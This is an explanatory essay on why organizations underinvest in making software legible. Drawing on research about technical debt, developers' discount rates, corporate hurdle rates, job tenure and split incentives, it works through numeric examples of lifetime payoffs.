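# Why organizations underinvest in legibility even when it pays over a system's lifetime

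## What does it mean for legible software to pay for itself?

Software legibility is how easily a competent person who did not build a system can understand what it does and why. It matters because software tends to stay in use long after it is written. A company may run the same billing system for a decade while people fix its faults, add features and adapt it to new tax rules. These maintainers are often not the code's authors, so they have to work out how it behaves before they change it. The same problem arises with research systems, such as the scripts a laboratory uses to process its data.

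Making work understandable takes extra time from its author, and that time, or the money that buys it, is the legibility cost. The return comes later and in small pieces, as maintainers spend fewer hours puzzling over the code. Organizations often decline to spend the extra time even when the savings would exceed it. To explain why, we first need to know what counts as a saving and when leaving code hard to read is a mistake.

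*Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021), a review of 54 studies in which people read code, uses "legibility" more narrowly, for visual features such as spacing and indentation, and "readability" for structure and meaning. The broad sense of legibility covers both, as well as things outside the code, such as a written guide to the system.

### What makes code legible

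Descriptive names are the easiest part of legibility to provide, because a programmer has to name every variable and function anyway and a good name takes little more than a moment's thought. In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2018) asked 72 professional developers to find defects in short pieces of code. Each developer worked with names that were single letters, abbreviations and whole words. They found defects 19 percent faster with whole words, while abbreviations did no better than single letters. Schankin, Berger and Holt, in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, measured a gain of about 14 percent for errors of meaning and none for errors of syntax, which a reader can spot without understanding the program. The gain also depends on the name being accurate. When Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects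 of Variable Names on Comprehension*, replaced the names in six production methods with single letters, nine professional developers did no worse on three of them, because the original names were poor or misleading. All of these experiments timed people on small tasks, so they show that names affect understanding but not how many hours a company would save over years.

Structure is the way an author divides a program into parts and connects them. Good structure lets a maintainer read one part and ignore the rest. *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) cites research that found developers spend about 60 percent of their time understanding programs, and an experiment in which tangled "spaghetti" code took 39.5 percent longer to understand than code without the tangle. Good structure takes design time at the start or, if the author skipped that, refactoring, which means rearranging code without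 changing what it does.

Refactoring is risky without tests, small programs that run the code and check its results. Tests let a maintainer change a part and learn within minutes whether something broke, and they show what the author expected the code to do. They take time to write, and someone has to keep them up to date. *QUPER-MAn* (2025), a method for setting maintainability targets, notes in its account of refactoring costs that an organization without tests may have to pay for them before it can safely refactor. The cost of restructuring an old system therefore often includes the cost of its missing tests.

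Documentation, the written explanation of what a system does and how to use or run it, takes time to write and keep current, since an outdated guide can mislead. It saves time for other people as well as programmers. Allman (2012), in *Managing Technical Debt*, points out that the staff who keep a service running may never see its code and depend on whatever documentation exists. He thinks leaving it out of a first prototype can be reasonable, but writing it gets harder every month because the developers forget.

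Forgetting does the most damage when the reasons behind code go unrecorded. A note on why the team rejected the obvious design, or why an odd-looking line must stay, may take ten minutes to write. Without it, a maintainer can see what the code does but not whether it is safe to change. Allman observes that most people have to study even their own year-old code to remember why they wrote it that way. In *Reframing Technical Debt*, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues report that participants at a 2024 workshop of researchers, practitioners and tool vendors saw the same problem in teams, where much knowledge of past design decisions lives only in the heads of experienced developers, who have to pass it on to junior colleagues in person. The case for documentation and recorded reasons rests on this kind of professional experience, and neither Allman nor the workshop's participants estimated the hours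 involved.

### Technical debt

The phrase in those last two titles goes back to a short report by the programmer Ward Cunningham. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes how a small team built a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities, and why they kept rewriting sections that already worked. Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly pays it back with a rewrite, but until then every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. He worried about whether programmers could still understand the program. Customers may be content with immature code, he wrote, but too much of it makes a program "unmasterable", with each programmer confined to one part, and the program eventually becomes too rigid to change.

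Technical debt has since become the general name for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes to a system more expensive. In the manifesto from the 2024 workshop, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025) define the debt's principal as what it would cost now to develop a better solution, and its interest as the additional cost a project bears in the meantime through slower work, extra defects and lost quality. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) applies the same two terms to scientific code.

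Unlike a bank loan, which accrues interest over time, technical debt incurs interest only when maintainers work on the bad code or deal with its failures. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026) gives the example of a system that nobody will change again because it is due to be replaced, so its bad code incurs no interest from later changes. Avgeriou and colleagues go further and don't count problems that incur no interest as technical debt, even when an automatic checker flags them.

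Technical debt is a legibility problem only where people don't understand what they have to change. Wiese's catalogue of types includes unreadable code, missing documentation and thin test coverage, but also old servers and passwords stored in plain text. A maintainer may understand an outdated server well and still have to replace it.

### The lifetime payoff

Whether a piece of legibility work is worth doing is then a sum. The lifetime payoff is all the later savings from the work, discounted to today, minus the legibility cost:

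$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{S_t}{(1+r)^{t/12}} - C$$

Here *C* is the cost today, *S<sub>t</sub>* is what maintainers save in month *t*, *T* is the number of months the system remains in use, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which delay reduces a benefit's value to a decision-maker. In debt terms, *C* is the principal, and the savings are the interest avoided by paying it early. Costs and savings can be measured in hours or money, as long as both use the same unit. The savings also include the time maintainers would have spent on defects caused by misreading the code.

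This is an ordinary net present value, the standard way to value an investment, but its inputs are hard to estimate. *Optimization in Software Engineering* (2019) recommends the measure for improvements to software decisions, but calls projecting the gains a challenging task. According to Avgeriou and colleagues, product managers rarely use net present value for technical debt. The savings depend on how often people will need to change the code, and nobody knows that for certain when the code is written.

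Underinvestment means not doing legibility work whose benefit to the organization over the system's lifetime would exceed the effort it takes. The definition counts the benefit to the whole organization, regardless of who spends or saves the hours. Code can therefore be messy, and even embarrass its programmers, without being a case of underinvestment. Allman similarly argues that there is no point in repaying technical debt if the interest will come to less than the repayment. The opposite error, which engineers call gold-plating, is polishing code when the benefit to later work will never make up for the effort.

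Suppose the author of a module, a self-contained part of a larger program, needs 40 extra hours to make it legible, and this saves the maintainers 3 hours a month for the 36 months until the company retires the module. Without discounting, the work breaks even in month 14 and saves 108 hours in all, for a net saving of 68 hours. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the 108 hours are worth about 94 today, and the net saving falls to about 54. The company still comes out ahead, so it is underinvesting if it skips the work.

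Suppose the same module is in a part of the program that people rarely work on, where legibility would save only half an hour a month. Over 36 months that saves 18 hours, 22 fewer than the tidying takes, so the company is right to leave the module alone, even though the code is just as hard to read.

A real program can look more like the quiet corner. In *Estimating the Breaking Point for Technical Debt*, Chatzigeorgiou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues calculated when cleaning up JUnit, a widely used Java testing tool, would break even. They left out discounting and simply divided the principal by the interest per version. Their software searched for the best arrangement of the program's parts and listed 330 refactorings that would reach it, about 41 hours of work at five to ten minutes each. From the size of past changes, they estimated that leaving the program as it was added a little over 5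 hours of work per version. The cleanup would therefore break even after 7.78 versions, or about 5.4 years at the average of 8.4 months per version.

The JUnit cleanup takes almost the same time upfront as the 40-hour module, but it saves about 0.6 hours a month rather than 3. It would save about 22 hours over 36 months, which is less than the time spent on it, but it would recover that time over ten years. Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues offer their figures as an illustration, and the estimate relies on rough assumptions, such as a programmer producing 25 lines of finished code an hour. It still shows how much the answer depends on how often the code changes and how long the system lasts, neither of which anyone can tell by looking at the code.

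### Does legibility pay in practice?

There is field evidence that legible software often pays for itself, at least on the savings side of the formula. For *Code Red*, Tornhill and Borg analysed 30,737 files from 39 proprietary codebases. A commercial tool called CodeScene scored the health of each file's code from 1 to 10, with lower scores for faults such as duplication and oversized components. They matched these scores with records from Jira, a program in which teams log tasks and bugs, to see how long people worked on each file. Files in the worst band had on average 15 times as many defects as healthy ones (3.70 against 0.25), a task in them took 124 percent longer, and the longest tasks took about nine times as long. This evidence has considerable limits. Only 350 files, about 1 percent, fell into the worst band. The companies were all CodeScene customers, and Tornhill works for the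 firm that sells it. The data are correlations, and Tornhill and Borg concede that having many defects might itself degrade a file. *Increasing, not Diminishing* (Borg, Pruvost and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis that added 40 more projects, found that the health score accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in defects between files and under 1 percent of the variation in time, without controlling for file size. So although the averages differ a great deal, a file's score predicts little about the next task in it. The score also doesn't reflect whether the reasons behind the code were recorded, and neither analysis measured the cost of improving the bad files.

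Even when making a module legible would save more time than it takes, as with the one that takes 40 hours, several things could keep anyone from doing the work. The savings arrive months or years later, and people give later benefits less weight, a habit that Tornhill and Borg blame for companies trading code quality for new features. An author who expects to change jobs within the year will be gone before month 14. Even if everybody stays, one team may spend the 40 hours while another saves the 108. The business managers who set the deadlines usually see late projects and system failures but not the technical debt that connects them, according to Wiese. A team already slowed down by bad code may have no hours left to improve it, and so falls further behind. And the work may save time overall only if the system survives. A start-up testing a product idea, the case that Azarang and Azarang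 Esfandiari (2026) model in *Strategic Technical Debt*, will throw away most of its code if the idea fails.

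## How heavily do engineers and firms discount savings that come later?

Delay is the easiest of these explanations to test because economists can measure discount rates. Someone with a high enough rate would turn down the work on the 40-hour module even though it saves 108 hours. The question is whether engineers or their employers have rates that high.

### How discounting works

Under exponential discounting, the standard model in economics, a benefit loses the same fraction of its value with every year of delay. At 10 percent a year, 110 hours saved next year are worth 100 saved today, and so are 121 hours saved the year after. Someone who discounts this way doesn't change their preferences as time passes. If they would rather save 115 hours in six years than 100 hours in five, they will still prefer to wait for the 115 when the five years are up.

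Researchers estimate a person's rate by asking how large a later benefit *F* would have to be to match a benefit *P* that comes *t* years sooner. The implied rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(F/P)}{t}$$

*Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* (Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues, 2019) applied this formula to software developers. The formula gives a continuously compounded rate ρ, which is lower than the equivalent yearly rate *r* in the formula for the lifetime payoff. The two rates are related by *r* = *e*<sup>ρ</sup> − 1. For example, a person who wants twice the savings for waiting one more year has a ρ of ln 2, or 69 percent, which is equivalent to a yearly rate of 100 percent.

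People's answers about delayed rewards rarely fit one constant discount rate. Becker and colleagues illustrate this with a 1981 experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked students to imagine winning a lottery prize and collecting it later. For a prize of $15, the median student wanted $30 after three months, $60 after a year or $100 after three years. The implied yearly rates are 277, 139 and 63 percent.

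Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern better. In its simplest form, a benefit *F* that is *t* years away is worth *F*/(1 + *kt*) today, where a larger *k* means more impatience. If *k* is 1, the benefit loses half its value in the first year of delay but only about 9 percent of its remaining value in the tenth.

Present bias is a simpler way to describe the same impatience. A present-biased person gives everything in the future the same reduced weight, whether it comes next month or in three years, and then discounts it further at an ordinary rate. The savings from the 40-hour module are worth 94 hours at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. An author who counts future hours at 40 percent of their value would see only 38 hours of savings against 40 hours of work today, and would decline. The same author would agree to do the work next quarter, because the cost would then also be in the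 future and count as only 16 hours. When next quarter arrives, the 40 hours count in full again and the author declines again.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which consumers found a coupon that took some effort to redeem more appealing when they would redeem it in the distant future, apparently because they discounted the effort more steeply than the reward. They suspect that something similar happens with technical debt.

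An implied rate also doesn't show why someone prefers the earlier benefit. They may be impatient, or they may doubt that the later one will arrive. The measurement method also affects the rate. Becker and colleagues cite a review of consumer experiments in which most of the reported rates lay between 0 and 500 percent, and another experiment in which telling people the interest rate on offer made them noticeably more patient.

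### Developers and the library that might save time

Becker and colleagues studied 33 developers from two large Greek companies, one that makes enterprise systems for banks, government and schools, and another that makes simulation software. Projects there typically run for two to three years and the products last more than ten, so the developers had reason to think about maintenance.

Each developer imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule, with a week to spare. They could spend five person-days either on a feature planned for the next round of work or on integrating a new library, a package of ready-made code. The library would add nothing for users but had a 60 percent chance of saving effort over the rest of the project. The developers gave the smallest saving, in person-days, that would make them choose the library. They did this first for a one-year project, which gave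 the baseline *P*, and then for projects of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 years. Like legibility work, integrating a library takes effort now for a chance of easier maintenance later.

The savings that developers required to justify the integration ranged from 1 day to 80. The integration takes five days and has a 60 percent chance of saving time, so it must save at least 8.3 days when it works to break even on average. At both companies, developers required larger savings for longer projects, as discounting predicts. Their implied discount rates varied widely for short projects but much less for ten-year projects, where nearly all were low. Three developers at the larger company asked for the same saving at every project length, so they did not discount at all.

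Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, put the median implied discount rate in that first study at about 70 percent for the two-year horizon, falling to roughly 40 percent by the fifth year. They then gave the same questionnaire to 129 people in six countries. The respondents came in 16 groups, including one Greek company with 44 people and four groups of one person each. Thirteen respondents were students. Answers ranged from 1 to 700 days, and the median rate was again positive and again fell as projects got longer.

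In the replication, respondents who had been responsible for more areas of work during their careers discounted less. They chose from a list of seven areas, including requirements, architecture, testing and maintenance. On a scale where 9 means no discounting over ten years and lower scores mean more, the median was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for the broadest. Age, years of work, training and how flexibly the respondent's team worked made no detectable difference. Fagerholm and colleagues speculate that people who have held several roles find it easier to picture the later consequences of a decision.

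That is plausible, and it would matter for legibility, since an author who has also been a maintainer knows what unreadable code is like to work with. But the statistical support is modest. The test for breadth gave a p-value of 0.02, and breadth was one of five traits tested. If none of the five had any effect, there would still be about a 10 percent chance of at least one result that strong.

A more serious problem is that the developers may not have read the question as intended. One explained that the library had to return its own five days plus the feature's five days "at least over every year". A developer who followed that rule would ask for 10 days from a one-year project, 20 from a two-year project and 50 from a five-year project. The formula then gives 69 percent for the two-year horizon and 40 percent for the five-year horizon, almost exactly the medians from the first study. The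 same rule scores 2.43 on the replication's scale, where the median was 2.46 for people with narrow experience and 2.43 for the German respondents. So the typical developer who seemed impatient may have wanted a fixed saving for every year the library was in use, which could be a reasonable standard for a tool that people use all the time and need not reflect impatience. This also casts doubt on the finding about breadth, because people with broader experience may have read the question differently.

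Becker and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a related misreading. Some participants seem to have entered a yearly saving when the question asked for a total. If so, the total savings they required from long projects were higher than their answers, and the study understates discounting. Both errors could be in the data, and nobody can tell how much they cancel out.

The scenario was also hypothetical, so nobody had to live with the choice. Both options took five days of work in the same week, so the questionnaire can't measure how developers feel about doing extra work immediately, which is where present bias would harm legibility most.

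*It's About Time*, a later study by much of the same group (Fagerholm, De los Ríos and colleagues), makes steep discounting look less common. The researchers sat with developers and other staff at companies in Colombia, Greece and Sweden, who thought aloud while answering a revised version of the question. Of the 50 people with usable answers, 18 discounted later savings, 21 were indifferent to the project's length, and 11 preferred later savings. The 21 include three people who would have taken the library for no saving at all. All but two of the 50 could name similar choices from their own work. The median person in this group did not discount. Together, the studies support the claim that many developers discount later savings, but they don't establish a rate.

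### What firms demand from an investment

The natural benchmark for a firm's discount rate is its cost of capital, the average return its lenders and shareholders require. The standard textbook advice is to accept any project that returns more than this, provided it is no riskier than the firm's usual business. In practice, managers set their own minimum return, called a hurdle rate, which is often much higher.

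The best recent evidence comes from *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025). Their team read 74,000 paragraphs from listed companies' calls with investors and analysts between 2002 and 2021, and recorded every explicit hurdle rate and every company's own estimate of its cost of capital. The average hurdle rate was 15.7 percent and the average cost of capital was 8.4 percent. Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, told analysts in 2014 that its cost of capital was 9 to 9.5 percent and that it required a 15 percent return on its investments.

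Many firms leave headquarters costs out of their project forecasts and compensate by raising the hurdle rate, which explains part of the gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital. In the 15 percent of observations where Gormsen and Huber were sure that the forecasts included all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5 percent, still about 3 points above the cost of capital.

In the United States, the premium of firms' hurdle rates over their cost of capital rose from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, according to Gormsen and Huber's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025). Capital became cheaper over those years, while most firms changed their hurdle less than once every five years. Most firms revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year, so they were not simply unaware of the change. On the calls, many managers defended a stable hurdle as a way to stop executives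 from expanding the company for its own sake. The hurdles also affect investment. When the gap between a firm's hurdle and its cost of capital widened by one point, its investment rate over the next year was 0.8 points lower.

These figures describe formal investment projects at large firms. A programmer deciding whether to spend an extra day on documentation does not submit a formal proposal. A hurdle rate is better read as a sign of how much firms value later returns when they calculate carefully.

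### Earnings targets

Listed firms also have to report profits every three months, which can make them favor the short term in a way that yearly discount rates don't capture. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed more than 400 financial executives and interviewed 20. In the survey, 78 percent said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. If their company looked likely to miss its earnings target, 80 percent would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Technology firms were more willing to do both, at 90 and 72 percent.

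One question isolated the effect of missing the analysts' forecast. The executives considered a project with a 16 percent return at a company whose capital cost 12 percent, so it was worth doing, but it would lower this quarter's earnings per share by ten cents. If the company would still match the forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average. If the ten cents meant missing it, the chance fell to 59 percent. A high hurdle rate might explain why the first figure is below 100 percent, but not the drop, because the project's return was the same in both cases.

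These answers concern hypothetical cases and come from the one in ten executives who responded, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that stated beliefs may not match actions. But the executives had little reason to exaggerate their willingness to destroy value. Most also thought that doing so was the lesser evil, because investors punish a missed target severely. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, an article based on the same research, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) conclude that companies lose more value by striving for earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time.

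How much earnings pressure affects code is less certain. In the interviews, executives mentioned delaying or cancelling software spending and deferring maintenance. But using 40 hours of a salaried programmer's time on legibility doesn't change the quarter's wage bill. It takes 40 hours away from feature work, so earnings pressure probably does more harm through hiring freezes, cancelled contracts and deadlines for features that would bring in revenue.

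A single postponement also does little damage. If the company will retire the 40-hour module on a fixed date, each quarter of delay loses 9 of the 108 hours the work would save. After seven quarters the work would still save 45 hours, slightly more than the 40 it takes. After eight it would save only 36, and the company would be right to leave the module alone, even though nobody had ever decided against the work.

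### Is discounting enough to explain neglect?

The table applies the rates from these studies to the 40-hour module and to the JUnit cleanup, which takes about as much work but recoups that work far more slowly. It assumes that JUnit stays in use for ten years and that the cleanup's savings arrive evenly over that time.

| Yearly discount rate | Where the rate comes from | Net hours, 40-hour module | Net hours, JUnit cleanup |
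|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | Average cost of capital, by firms' own estimates | 56 | 10 |
| 11.5% | Average hurdle rate with headquarters costs in the forecast | 52 | 5 |
| 15.7% | Average hurdle rate as firms report it | 47 | −2 |
| 27.5% | Hurdle rate that only 5 percent of observations exceed | 36 | −13 |
| 49% | Median developer in the first study, five-year horizon | 22 | −23 |
| 100% | Median developer in the first study, two-year horizon | 4 | −30 |
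| 120% | Rate at which the module just breaks even | 0 | −32 |

Discounting the hours saved at any plausible corporate rate doesn't come close to explaining why a firm would skip this work on the module. The work nets about 54 hours at 10 percent a year and still nets 36 at 27.5 percent. The net saving reaches zero only at about 120 percent a year, or 79 percent on the continuous scale that the developer studies use.

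Some individual developers might be impatient enough to turn the module down. At the two-year horizon, the median answer in the first study leaves a margin of only 4 hours, so a good part of that group would turn it down if their answers reflected their real preferences. But the two-year answers are the most open to misreading. The same group's answers also imply a much lower discount rate at longer horizons, and most people in the later study did not discount at all.

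Discounting matters more for work that pays back slowly. The JUnit cleanup is worth doing at the average cost of capital, but a firm that required the average reported hurdle of 15.7 percent would reject it. If that firm's capital costs 8.4 percent, and the higher hurdle isn't there to cover costs missing from the forecast, the firm is underinvesting. Much of the tidying in old, stable programs is probably similar, with modest savings spread over many years.

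Discounting can also rule out an investment when other doubts have already weakened the case for it. Suppose a manager applies the 15.7 percent hurdle to the 40-hour module but believes only half of the promised savings. Those savings are then worth about 43 hours, and the margin shrinks to about 3 hours.

Something other than the discount rate must explain why organizations underinvest in work with a quick and fairly certain return. In the replication, Fagerholm and colleagues point out that staff turnover, incentives and the way a company divides its work can make steep discounting reasonable for the person who decides. A developer who expects to change teams next spring may have a low discount rate and still put no value on hours that someone else will save after that.

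## Who pays for legibility, and who is still there when it saves time?

A patient developer may still put no value on hours saved after they move to another team, because someone else gets those savings. The same thing can happen when the author stays for years but other people do the maintenance. Persuading authors to stay longer would help only in the first case.

### The author who leaves

Suppose the author who spent 40 extra hours making the module legible does all its maintenance and leaves after 12 months. The extra work saves 3 hours a month, so the author has recovered 36 of the 40 hours by then. The company uses the module for two more years and gains 68 hours overall.

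The author falls only 4 hours short of breaking even, but the estimate of 36 hours saved is probably too high. Legibility mostly helps people who did not build the system, and authors remember much of their own code for the first few months. If the work saved its author only 1 hour a month, it would save 12 hours in a year and only 36 over the full 36 months.

Authors normally tidy during working hours, so the employer pays for that time as well as the time later spent puzzling over unclear work. The author gives up 40 hours of progress on features that would count in this year's appraisal. The calculation therefore describes someone whose standing depends on their own output and who gives no weight to a successor's time. Few people are that selfish, but the calculation shows which behavior the job rewards.

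### How long do developers stay?

In January 2024, the median American in a computer or mathematical job had been with the same employer for 4.3 years, down from 5.0 in 2014, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median years of tenure with current employer*. This category includes other computing jobs as well as programming. The median for all workers was 3.9 years. It had risen to 4.1 years by January 2026, when 20.6 percent of workers had been with their employer for a year or less, according to EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026).

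These figures measure how long people have been in their current jobs so far. If everyone had the same chance of leaving in any year, a median of 4.3 years would mean that about 15 percent leave each year. The true chance is probably higher for new employees and lower for veterans.

A chance of leaving works like extra discounting. Suppose the author does a share *m* of the maintenance and has a chance *q* of leaving in any year. The work is then worth this much to them:

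$$P_{\text{author}} = m\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t\left(\frac{1-q}{1+r}\right)^{t/12} - C$$

The other letters mean the same as in the formula for the lifetime payoff, and the two formulas agree when *m* = 1 and *q* = 0. For an author who does all the maintenance and discounts at 10 percent a year, a 15 percent chance of leaving has the same effect as raising the discount rate to 29 percent. The module's savings are then worth about 94 hours to the company and 74 to the author, which is still far more than 40. The work would remain worthwhile to the author until the chance of leaving reached about 50 percent a year, so ordinary movement between employers can't explain why people who maintain their own code would leave it unreadable.

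But people can leave a module without leaving the company. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2024* (2024) explains that before 1983 its survey asked people when they had started their present job. Someone with ten years at a company who had become a manager a year earlier might have answered either ten years or one, so the agency reworded the question to measure time with the employer. For legibility, time in the current role is often the more useful measure.

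Microsoft engineers seem to stay with the company much longer than they stay on one team. In *A Study of the Organizational Dynamics of Software Teams*, Hilton and Begel (2018) examined personnel records for more than 90,000 engineers, who had been with the company for 8.9 years on average, and reported that they change teams often. They also surveyed 374 engineers who had changed teams. About 53 percent had left a team because some change was coming, such as a reorganization or a new technology, and 39 percent wanted a new challenge or location. Roughly a quarter of the departures were involuntary, so those engineers could hardly have planned for them. Because the survey covered only people who had moved, it can't show how common moving is.

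Some organizations have engineers change teams regularly. Microsoft (2015) described on its developer blog how its engineers choose their teams again each cycle. Managers once "begged" an engineer at the core of a feature team to stay for one more cycle and promised him first choice the next time. The post also describes encouraging people who have worked on the same technology for a long time to consider moving, for their own development. Moving may be good for the engineers, but it gives each of them less time to benefit from code they have tidied.

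Time spent in a team is harder to measure, because personnel records are kept for purposes such as budgets and payroll and seldom show who works together. Adams, Vergara Hidd and colleagues (2025), in *Organizations, teams, and job mobility*, had to reconstruct the teams of more than 70,000 civilians who worked in US Army acquisition between 2012 and 2020 from monthly records. They counted a team as new whenever two or more people transferred into or out of it together. Under that rule, an author who stays in the same job can be counted as changing teams because two colleagues left together, and would still be there to maintain the module. If an author does move on after 12 months on average, with the same chance of moving every month, they can expect to get back about 32 of the 40 hours, even without discounting.

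### What happens to the code when people leave

Authors have a weak reason to prepare for departures, which matters mainly if departures do harm. The most detailed study of this question in open-source software is by Foucault and colleagues (2015), who looked at five projects. According to *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), they divided each project's code into modules and correlated several turnover rates for each module with its number of bugs relative to its size. Higher rates of people leaving the project altogether were associated with worse quality. According to *Free Open Source Communities Sustainability* (2024), newcomers had no effect, and developers moving between modules within the project mostly had none.

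Five projects is a small sample, and a correlation can't show whether departures damaged the modules or people left because the modules were already bad. The result for internal moves is plausible, though, because a developer who has moved to another module can still answer questions about the old one. If something similar happens inside companies, a change of team does less damage than a resignation. But it reduces the author's incentive to make the code legible just as much, because the hours saved go to whoever took over.

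Companies seem to suffer from departures too. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) cites a study by Mockus (2010), which found that departures might make defects more likely in commercial projects. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) reports that projects with more orphaned code, meaning code whose authors have left, have more defects, and that a newcomer needs considerable time to understand a project as well as the departed core developer did. The full title of *Myth* (2024) treats the danger of losing core developers as a myth, but the paper cites a study of 174 open-source projects in which those with higher turnover tended to fix bugs more slowly.

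Rigby and colleagues tried to estimate how much knowledge a project could lose when developers leave. They studied Google's open-source browser Chrome and a closed-source system at the telecommunications company Avaya, borrowing methods that banks use to estimate their losses in a bad year. The methods count the files that no current developer knows after a wave of departures, and compare a bad wave with an average one. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) summarizes earlier work on such losses as showing that projects with very high turnover could lose up to five times the expected amount. It also points out that this work assumed only a file's writers know it. A developer who has reviewed a file, or repeatedly used it, may know it well enough to take over, so the real losses are probably smaller.

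*Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports on interviews at a national space research center, where 6 of 10 interviewees said that developers often joined and left, and that the center lost lessons from past failures as a result. Senior staff passed on their lessons one-to-one, so they had to explain them again when new people arrived. One interviewee said that "every six months someone will join and someone will leave". The lessons people did write down were scattered over several platforms, and others had trouble finding them.

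The studies measure what happens after a departure, so they don't show that developers who expect to leave write less legible code. A departing author may have done everything right. The studies do suggest that a careful handover is worth more than the 3 hours a month in the example, at least in the first months after the author goes. The loss may also be uneven. *Myth* cites research on five large industrial projects in which people who worked mostly on documentation tended to leave sooner than people who worked on source code.

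### Managers who need quick results

An author may have little say if a manager decides how the team spends its time. *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results*, an influential 1985 paper by the economist M. P. Narayanan, models why managers who are as patient as anybody else still choose quick returns. In the model, nobody knows at first how able a manager is, so employers judge ability by early profits and set pay accordingly. The manager can choose between a project that earns a little soon and one that earns more later, and shareholders can't see which projects were available. Choosing the quick one makes the manager look able early and raises their pay, while the shareholders lose the difference. The temptation is weaker for experienced managers, because employers already have a good idea of their ability.

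The same reasoning applies to a manager who runs the module's team for one year and then takes a better job. Suppose two such managers run identical teams. The first approves the 40 hours, ships a feature a week late, and leaves after the team has recovered 36 of them. The second skips the work and ships on time. The first manager's successor inherits 72 hours of future savings and the second's inherits none, but the people outside the team who decide promotions can't see that difference. They see a better record for the second manager, who may also have the lower discount rate.

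This is a theoretical result about company investments, and it depends on early results influencing a career and on other people not seeing the alternatives. The alternatives are probably harder to see for code than for a factory, while the influence of early results on a career varies. A manager who expects to run the same team for five years will gain all 108 hours, since the whole team's time counts toward their results. Managers therefore have a better reason than individual programmers to want legible code, as long as they stay.

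### When somebody else does the maintenance

Even if the author stays for all 36 months, they lose time if they share the maintenance equally with three colleagues. The module still saves 108 hours, but the author saves only 27 of them, 13 fewer than the 40 the work took. The table shows how many hours the author gets back for those 40, without discounting, for different lengths of stay and shares of the maintenance.

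| Author stays for | Does all the maintenance | Does half | Does a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 24 months | 72 | 36 | 18 |
| 36 months | 108 | 54 | 27 |

The company gains 68 hours in all nine cases, but in six of them the author gets back fewer than the 40 hours they spent. An author who stays to the end needs to do at least 37 percent of the maintenance to break even. With a 10 percent discount rate and a 15 percent yearly chance of leaving, the break-even share rises to about 54 percent. Sharing maintenance is normal and often wise, because more than one person then knows the code, but it makes the incentive problem far more common than short tenure alone would.

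The gap is widest where the author does no maintenance. Economists call this a split incentive: one party pays for an improvement and another gets the benefit. For example, under a fixed-price contract, a contractor who spends the extra 40 hours loses them from its profit, while the client's staff save the 108. In principle the two could agree on an extra payment. Any amount worth between 40 and 94 hours would leave both better off, if an hour is worth the same to each and the client discounts at 10 percent. But a rival bidder who skips the work can quote less, and the client may see no difference between the bids except price. The contractor's incentive is worse still if it also expects to maintain the module and bill by the hour, because it can't charge for the hours that legibility saves.

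A company can create the same problem by how it divides its budgets. Suppose the module is part of a project with a budget of 400 hours. Making it legible puts the project 10 percent over budget, and the project manager has to explain the overrun within weeks. The savings are spread over three years as slightly lower maintenance costs in another manager's budget. Research groups face a similar division when a grant pays for an analysis but ends before the next student inherits the scripts.

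The same problem arises between developers and operators, the people who keep a service running. Allman notes that operators may never see the code, which makes the problem worse because they then depend entirely on documentation that the developers don't need. If a missing guide adds 3 hours a month to the operators' work, the developers may never hear about it. Some companies therefore make teams run the services they build.

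### What rented homes show about split incentives

Split incentives are easier to measure in housing than in software. A landlord decides whether to insulate a rented home, but the tenant usually pays the heating bill. If tenants could see how well a home was insulated, they might pay enough extra rent to cover the landlord's cost. But they can't easily see inside the walls, so the landlord has little reason to insulate.

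Gillingham, Harding and Rapson (2012), in *Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption*, tested this with a 2003 survey of 20,933 Californian households. Owner-occupiers who paid for their own heating were about 20 percent more likely than other households to have attic or ceiling insulation, and about 13 percent more likely to have insulation in the outside walls. These figures allow for the home's size, age and type, the local climate, and household income. The wall result is statistically weaker than the attic result. Owners and renters may also differ in ways the survey didn't record.

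In the reverse arrangement, the occupant controls the heating and someone else pays. Households that paid for their own heating were 16 percent more likely to change the setting at night than those that didn't. Occupants who don't pay are like developers who can write confusing code because another team repairs it.

These effects on what people do are sizable, but the effect on energy use was small. Using deliberately generous assumptions, Gillingham and colleagues calculated what would happen if renters' homes were as well insulated as owners' homes. A renter using gas for heating would save about 605 cubic feet a year, compared with the 32,572 used by the average household in the survey. Carbon emissions would fall by about 110,000 tonnes, out of 28 million from California's homes, not counting electricity. Only about a quarter of the homes were rented, and much of the housing already had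 insulation. They concluded that split incentives should be a side issue in climate policy, although cheap measures such as telling tenants about the insulation might still be worthwhile.

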